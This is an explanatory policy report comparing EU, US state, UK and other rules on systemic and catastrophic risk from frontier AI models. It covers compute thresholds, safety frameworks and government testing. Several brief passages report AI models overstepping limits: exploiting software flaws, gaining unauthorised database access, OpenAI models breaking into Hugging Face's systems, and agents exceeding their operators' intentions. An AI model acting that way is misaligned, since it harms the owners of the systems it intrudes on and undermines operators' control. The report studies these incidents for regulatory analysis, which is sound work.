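# Government standards for systemic risk from frontier AI: the voluntary codes and mandatory rules of 2025 compared

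## Systemic risk and the rules that address it

In European Union law on artificial intelligence, systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. Governments worry most about models that help people build biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or escape their operators' control. Until 2025, Europe and the United States relied mainly on companies' own promises to limit these dangers. That year the EU began to apply legal duties to the companies behind these models, and California enacted the first US state law on such models. Other governments chose pledges, testing agreements or lighter statutes.

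*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's law, notes that AI models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### General-purpose and frontier models

The rules apply to models, the trained programs inside products such as chatbots and coding assistants. EU law calls these products systems. Lawmakers focused on models because one model can be part of thousands of systems, and a fault in it appears in all of them at once.

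The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The provider of such a model is the company that develops it and places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

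American state laws start from a similar idea under another name. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which people in the field count in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Outside the statutes, "frontier model" loosely means any model among the most capable at the time.

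The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out the Act's four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. These levels apply to AI systems according to their use. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk even if it runs on a modest model, and social scoring is illegal. Systemic risk is a separate category that applies to models regardless of their use, so a model can pose systemic risk before anyone has built a product on it.

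### Two definitions of the danger

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider through the businesses that build on the model to their customers.

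Under the first condition, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The standard therefore rises each time a stronger model appears. A danger that any small, old model could cause just as well falls outside the definition, however serious it may be. The definition also contains no numbers, so the provider has to judge what counts as "significant", and then so does the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

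California's law is full of numbers. Its term is catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

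- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk also does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

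An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly staff analysis. The figure had dropped to more than 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis, while the $1 billion threshold had not changed. The earlier draft also counted damage to "rights in money or property", which is broader than the final wording.

If an AI agent, acting alone, broke into a bank and stole $1.2 billion, that would be a catastrophic risk under California's definition, and very likely a systemic risk under the EU's if European customers or markets suffered. If criminals used a model to defraud a million households of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but they would come from a million small incidents, so California's definition, on its plain wording, probably does not cover them. It also does not clearly cover a cyberattack in which a human hacker directs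 the model at every step, because the second item on its list requires the absence of meaningful human oversight, and it does not cover mass manipulation of voters. The EU definition can cover all of these cases, provided that the risk stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The EU's wording has its own gaps. A disaster wholly outside Europe counts only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, whereas California's definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, including use inside the company. This second gap is narrower in practice. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider has to inform the Commission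 once it knows that a model in development will rank among the most advanced, which may be well before release.

These differences matter because the definition determines which risks a company has to look for. California's duties to set thresholds, run assessments and apply safeguards all refer to catastrophic risk, so a company could meet every one of them without testing whether its model can manipulate people. A company could not do this in Europe. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, along with cybersecurity and loss of human control, among the risks that the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address.

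The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have since adopted California's definition almost word for word. New York's act also makes explicit that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. Without that clause, a drop in share prices after an AI incident could pass the $1 billion threshold by itself.

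### Four kinds of standard

The standards governments have set up are better sorted by what happens to a company that ignores them than by the labels "voluntary" and "mandatory," which are too coarse.

A company that breaks a public pledge risks bad publicity. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks (written policies for assessing and limiting severe risks), are pledges of this kind, and no authority can fine a company for breaking them. California's legislature justified acting partly by finding that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated this finding almost word for word.

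A voluntary code is also much harder to ignore when companies can use it to show that they comply with a law, as they can with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the Code). Independent experts drafted it with many outside parties, and no company has to sign. But the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and a company that doesn't must prove in some other way that it meets them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

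SB 53 is a different type of measure, a law that requires companies to write their own rules and then follow them. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The company decides the substance, since the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a bill analysis by staff of the California Legislature. A company breaks this type of law by publishing nothing, by misleading the public about its risks or its compliance, or by departing from its own framework. In New York, departing from the framework can cost up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

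The obvious weakness is that a company with an undemanding framework has little to violate. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California also has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues present the same law as "trust but verify": companies hold most of the expertise and design their own practices, while public bodies check their claims. The case for this arrangement is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Acting early could lock in measures that do not work, but waiting could leave people exposed. A disclosure law at least produces evidence for the next round of legislation.

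The campaigners have the stronger argument on verification, at least as far as California's statute goes. The state receives incident reports and summaries of companies' assessments of risk from internal use, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois's later act goes beyond those of California and New York by making developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

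The remaining laws prescribe conduct directly or require approval. The AI Act is one of them, although its central requirement is broad. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, whatever their own policies say. If a provider does not, the Commission can evaluate the model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published when the powers took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) adds that the Commission can demand documents and order corrective measures.

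Fewer governments require approval before release. China comes closest, with security assessments and registration for services offered to the public that could sway opinion. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but New York's filing involves no judgement on whether a model is safe. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so that the state knows whom to contact and whom to bill for the cost of supervision.

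A company can be subject to several of these standards at once. OpenAI, for example, joined the Seoul commitments, signed the Code, and has duties under the AI Act and SB 53.

### The main instruments and their dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change these dates for general-purpose models.

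The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Arendt's *AI Act* timeline.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026.

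New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that it be changed later. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Such conditional signings are customary in New York, where the later changes are called chapter amendments, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how they brought the act into line with California's. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore cover a version that never took effect.

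Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed a bill regulating AI that aims to mitigate its risks (Dougherty, 2026).

| Instrument | Date | Issuing body | Legal status | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (China) | July 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China with other agencies | Binding regulation | 15 August 2023 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | AI companies, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK | Public pledge | No legal effect |
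| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024 | European Union | Binding law | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Passage December 2024 | National Assembly | Binding law | 22 January 2026 |
| AI Promotion Act (Japan) | Passage May 2025 | National Diet | Statute without penalties | In stages, June to September 2025 |
| The Code | Publication 10 July 2025 | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | Voluntary; serves to show compliance with the AI Act | Confirmation as adequate 1 August 2025 |
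| SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025 | State of California | Binding law; companies write their own frameworks | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Signature 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | State of New York | Binding law; companies write their own frameworks | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Signature 6 July 2026 | State of Illinois | Binding law; own frameworks plus yearly audit | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

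Lawyers disagree about whether the California, New York and Illinois statutes amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto one, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork of state laws. The statutes' shared definitions support the first view, but their requirements differ. A company that takes the full 15 days California usually allows for reporting a critical safety incident would miss New York's 72-hour limit, and only Illinois will require an auditor's report.

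The question is partly theoretical for now. As of December 2026, only one of the three laws, California's, is in force, and the EU has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months.

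## Which models and companies are covered

Whether these laws apply to a model depends first on how much computation was used to train it, which the EU, South Korea and the three US states all measure in FLOP. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's. Unlike the states, the EU also allows exceptions for models above and below its threshold.

### The European test

The AI Act defines general-purpose models without a numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large amount of data. The criterion is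 only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it is versatile enough. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 version of the law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps this threshold.

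The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies plan large training runs and reserve chips well ahead, so the guidelines expect a provider to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. This means the Commission can learn of a model before it is trained. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, even after release, because later training adds to the total.

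A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must prove, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is an exception and is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, so a model that is capable of helping someone build a weapon still counts as posing that risk even if it refuses to help. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the provider's arguments. The provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

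The standard of "the most advanced models" rises as models improve, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed unless someone changes it. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case for rebuttal at the end of 2026 than it would have had in August 2025. In judging a rebuttal, the Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, according to a Commission Q&A. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

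### Modified, open-weight and older models

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, but very few of them become providers of a general-purpose model as a result. Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company can therefore come under the rules with a smaller modification if the original provider kept its figures secret.

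A modifier whose changes to a model with systemic risk exceed the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission itself, but its documentation needs to cover only those changes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

If the original provider does the extra training, the result is not a new model, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities.

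Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Their providers can skip the technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a model must have an open licence, which cannot bar commercial use or require a separate agreement from companies with many users. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines adds that the provider may not make money from access to the model. None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models.

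The guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline to the whole lifecycle of any model already on the market before August 2025. On this reading, a company that keeps improving an older base model has until August 2027 to bring the improved versions into compliance too, but a model from a new pre-training run counts as new and gets no grace period. Providers of older models need not retrain them if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify not doing so.

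### The test in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53's count toward the states' 10^26 threshold includes the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses, or intends to use, that much computation itself.

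The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers counts affiliates' revenue and is measured over the previous calendar year, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains for the Illinois law. Developers below the threshold don't need a safety framework, but they must still publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

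The test is based on sales, not investment, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells little has only the lighter duties, even if its model is the most capable in the world. The EU has no revenue threshold for systemic risk, so the same start-up would have to assess and mitigate that risk as soon as it offered the model there. On this point the EU's rule fits the stated purpose better, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. The argument for the states' approach is that it spares small companies the cost of compliance.

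The laws also differ in geographical reach. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that California and Illinois set no minimum level of activity in the state, while New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world once their model is on the EU market. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding use there. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

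### Calculating training compute

The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute, provided that they judge the result accurate to within 30%. One method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines' example assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 23 days, and 100,000 chips would reach the states' threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

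The other method works from the design of the model. For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to correct its errors takes about four more.

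A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that this model carries systemic risk, but it is not a frontier model under the US state laws. It would become one if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds both thresholds.

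The formula overstates the compute of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the guidelines' general rule applies, and compute is the number of passes through the model multiplied by the operations in each pass. In practice, the number of active parameters replaces the total in the formula. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion parameters on each token, processing 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the dense model's figure.

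| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters, dense (an example from the guidelines) | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the general-purpose line | Not a frontier model |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 400 billion parameters, dense | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
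| 1 trillion parameters, dense | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model |

These figures cover only the main training run, but the Commission wants providers to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities toward the systemic-risk threshold. If a company generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of any other, usually stronger, model whose outputs it used to train this one (a method called distillation).

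### How many models pass each line

Public counts are rough because outsiders often have to estimate training compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* attributes to the research group Epoch AI a count of more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026. Tech Jack Solutions rates this evidence as weak, and its headline describes the number as more than doubling, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold in the following months.

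The number of models above 10^26 is harder to establish. It cannot exceed the number above the EU's threshold, which is lower, and it is probably much smaller. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list covers only the EU's category, so it would not show which models exceed the states' threshold.

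### Compute as a measure of risk

Critics object that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Their clearest example is distillation, which can give a small model much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU's total for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one, though it includes compute used to generate private training data. Models can often solve harder problems when given more compute at run time, but neither the EU nor the states count this towards their thresholds because it is not training. Training methods also improve, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year.

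The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It defends the measure because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which a company can estimate fairly easily. The company also knows this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

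This defence works for the EU, at least on paper, because the Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold and designate a dangerous one below it. It is much weaker for the states, where the threshold is the only test. If a company distils a model that could help make a biological weapon and stays below 10^26 FLOP, the model is not a frontier model under their laws, and no official can designate it as one.

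Even in the EU, designation is slower and less certain than an automatic presumption. The Commission has also given the systemic-risk criteria less attention than the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria among the work to set aside.

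The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who supported a revision, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but also more models that are dangerous despite modest training compute, so raising it makes sense only if the Commission is also ready to designate such models.

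In California, only the legislature can change the definitions that determine which models and companies are covered. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update them.

### Models used only inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues from this incident that companies cannot assume their unreleased models fall outside the AI Act. Whether the Act covers these models is especially important because AI companies use their own models heavily in AI research, where a powerful model can do a great deal without being released to customers.

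The Act's main duties depend on a model being placed on the market, which can include some internal use. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot could well meet that description.

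Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a provider's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes. The Commission also defines a model broadly, which could bring more internal versions under the Act. It treats an internal version and a public one from the same pre-training run as the same model, and the duties apply throughout that model's lifecycle.

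Companies have a serious counterargument because the Act excludes research and prototyping models. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) points out that the same recital repeats this exclusion. A laboratory could argue that a model used only to help its researchers build the next model fits the exclusion exactly. Recitals also guide the interpretation of EU law without creating duties, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Act probably covers an internal model that supports a company's public products, but it is much less certain to cover one that never leaves the research department and shares no pre-training run with a public model.

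The state laws are clearer, because a company becomes a frontier developer in California when it begins to train a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. A large developer's safety framework in California must address the risks of internal use, and Illinois will require the same from 2028. But the transparency report on a model is due only at deployment, so the public may never learn that an internal model exists. New York's act also depends on location, so a model that a company develops and uses only in California appears to fall outside it.

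## Pledges and government testing without legal duties

Any company in the world can sign a pledge, including those beyond the reach of a government's statutes. A pledge can also cover a model from the start of its development, which avoids the uncertainty over models that are never released. However, a government that relies on a pledge has no means of making the company keep it.

### The Seoul commitments

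The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East. Meta and xAI also signed, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Others joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia. The reference site Longterm Wiki counts 20 signatories.

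The companies promised to assess their models' risks throughout the lifecycle, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce a risk enough. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

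The promise to hold a model back is stricter than anything in SB 53, which does not itself forbid any release. Taken literally, it could oblige a company to abandon a training run. But each company decides where to set its threshold, whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that lets a novice build a biological weapon, and another at a model that gives a trained biologist substantial help. The first could release a model that the second would have to withhold, without either breaking its promise. No authority could stop the second company from raising its threshold to match the first.

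Outsiders can at least see whether a company has published a framework, and California's legislature cited uneven reporting when it passed SB 53.

### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Safety frameworks are hard to compare because each company uses its own format. The G7 countries have a standard questionnaire, which grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process that Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency. That process produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has run the questionnaire since February 2025. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover practices such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) reports that the answers also deal with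 governance, safety research and content authentication.

Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and must report again at least every 12 months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the answers in full and warns readers that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them beforehand. Taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, and being on the OECD's list is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

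The first batch contained reports from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The number had reached 25 by May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a policy group that follows the scheme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all submitted reports, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), as did telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the scheme to attract more small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026).

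This breadth suits the G7's aim of spreading good practice, but it does little about systemic risk, which comes from a handful of companies. Readers can learn from the reports that a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but they have no independent confirmation that the tests took place or were hard enough to be informative. The reports are still a useful record, because a journalist or former employee who knows that a company's signed answer is false can use it as evidence against the company.

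### Testing by government institutes

Government testing is a stronger check because officials examine the model themselves. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI works directly with developers to find weaknesses in leading models so that the companies can fix them before the models are widely used.

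Much of the testing concerns cyberattacks. AISI measures the length of task a model can reliably complete, judged by how hard the task is for people. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in September 2026, reported that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI later found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. AISI also studies subjects further from security, such as whether a model admits to being an AI when asked.

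AISI publishes trend reports, new benchmarks and parts of its research software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open source so other testers can use it. According to AISI, it also agreed that month with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to unreleased models for national security testing, as JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reported. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration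 that had put rapid innovation first.

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In its November report *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. The last gap remains even when a company cooperates fully, because it could give AISI a month with a model, receive an alarming result and still release the model the next day.

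### The White House framework

American companies have more reason to cooperate, because their government has other powers over them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order giving federal agencies 60 days to design a classified way of benchmarking models and a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable ones. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

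The White House has shared the text only with the participating companies. Some terms appear in the order, but others are known only from reporting such as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

| Element | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Up to 30 days before public release, for the government and "trusted partners" | Public, in the order |
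| Models | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities | Threshold classified |
| Tests | Benchmarks of cyber capabilities | Classified |
| Decision on which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency | Public, in the order |
| Protection of the models | High-security storage and detailed access logs | Press reports only |
| Trusted partners | No names; unclear whether foreign governments qualify | Unpublished |
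| Text of the framework | Only for participating companies | Unclassified but unpublished |

Accounts differ on who joined. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. These accounts could both be true if the companies accepted the terms informally, but attending the meeting does not prove that a company has submitted a model.

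The government has a good reason to keep its hacking benchmarks secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities officials fear most. This reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, which the order did not classify. A White House official told Axios only that unclassified material does not need to be broadcast to everyone. Because of the secrecy, companies outside the process cannot tell whether a model they are building would qualify. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for the criteria, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

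Officials also told the companies that they would not seek tests of open-weight models for now. That is a serious gap, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a danger emerges after release, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

American companies probably cannot refuse in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the arrangement amounts to soft compliance, since a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Two events in June support this view. The Department of Commerce used an export control order to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. The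 voluntary framework has no penalty of its own, but companies know that the government can restrict their models by other means.

Such pressure can achieve what a pledge cannot, but it lacks the safeguards of a statute. A company subject to the AI Act can read its duties in advance. When officials issue an export order based on a secret threshold, the company cannot check whether they are treating it like its competitors, and the public cannot judge whether they are acting on safety grounds.

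At the end of September, the White House added a separate pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) adds that the plan deals with oversight by company boards. Like the testing framework, the pledge is voluntary, but Senate negotiators were by then drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

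### The UK's position on legislation

The UK government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026, although the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported over the summer that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In a September letter to the Commons committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

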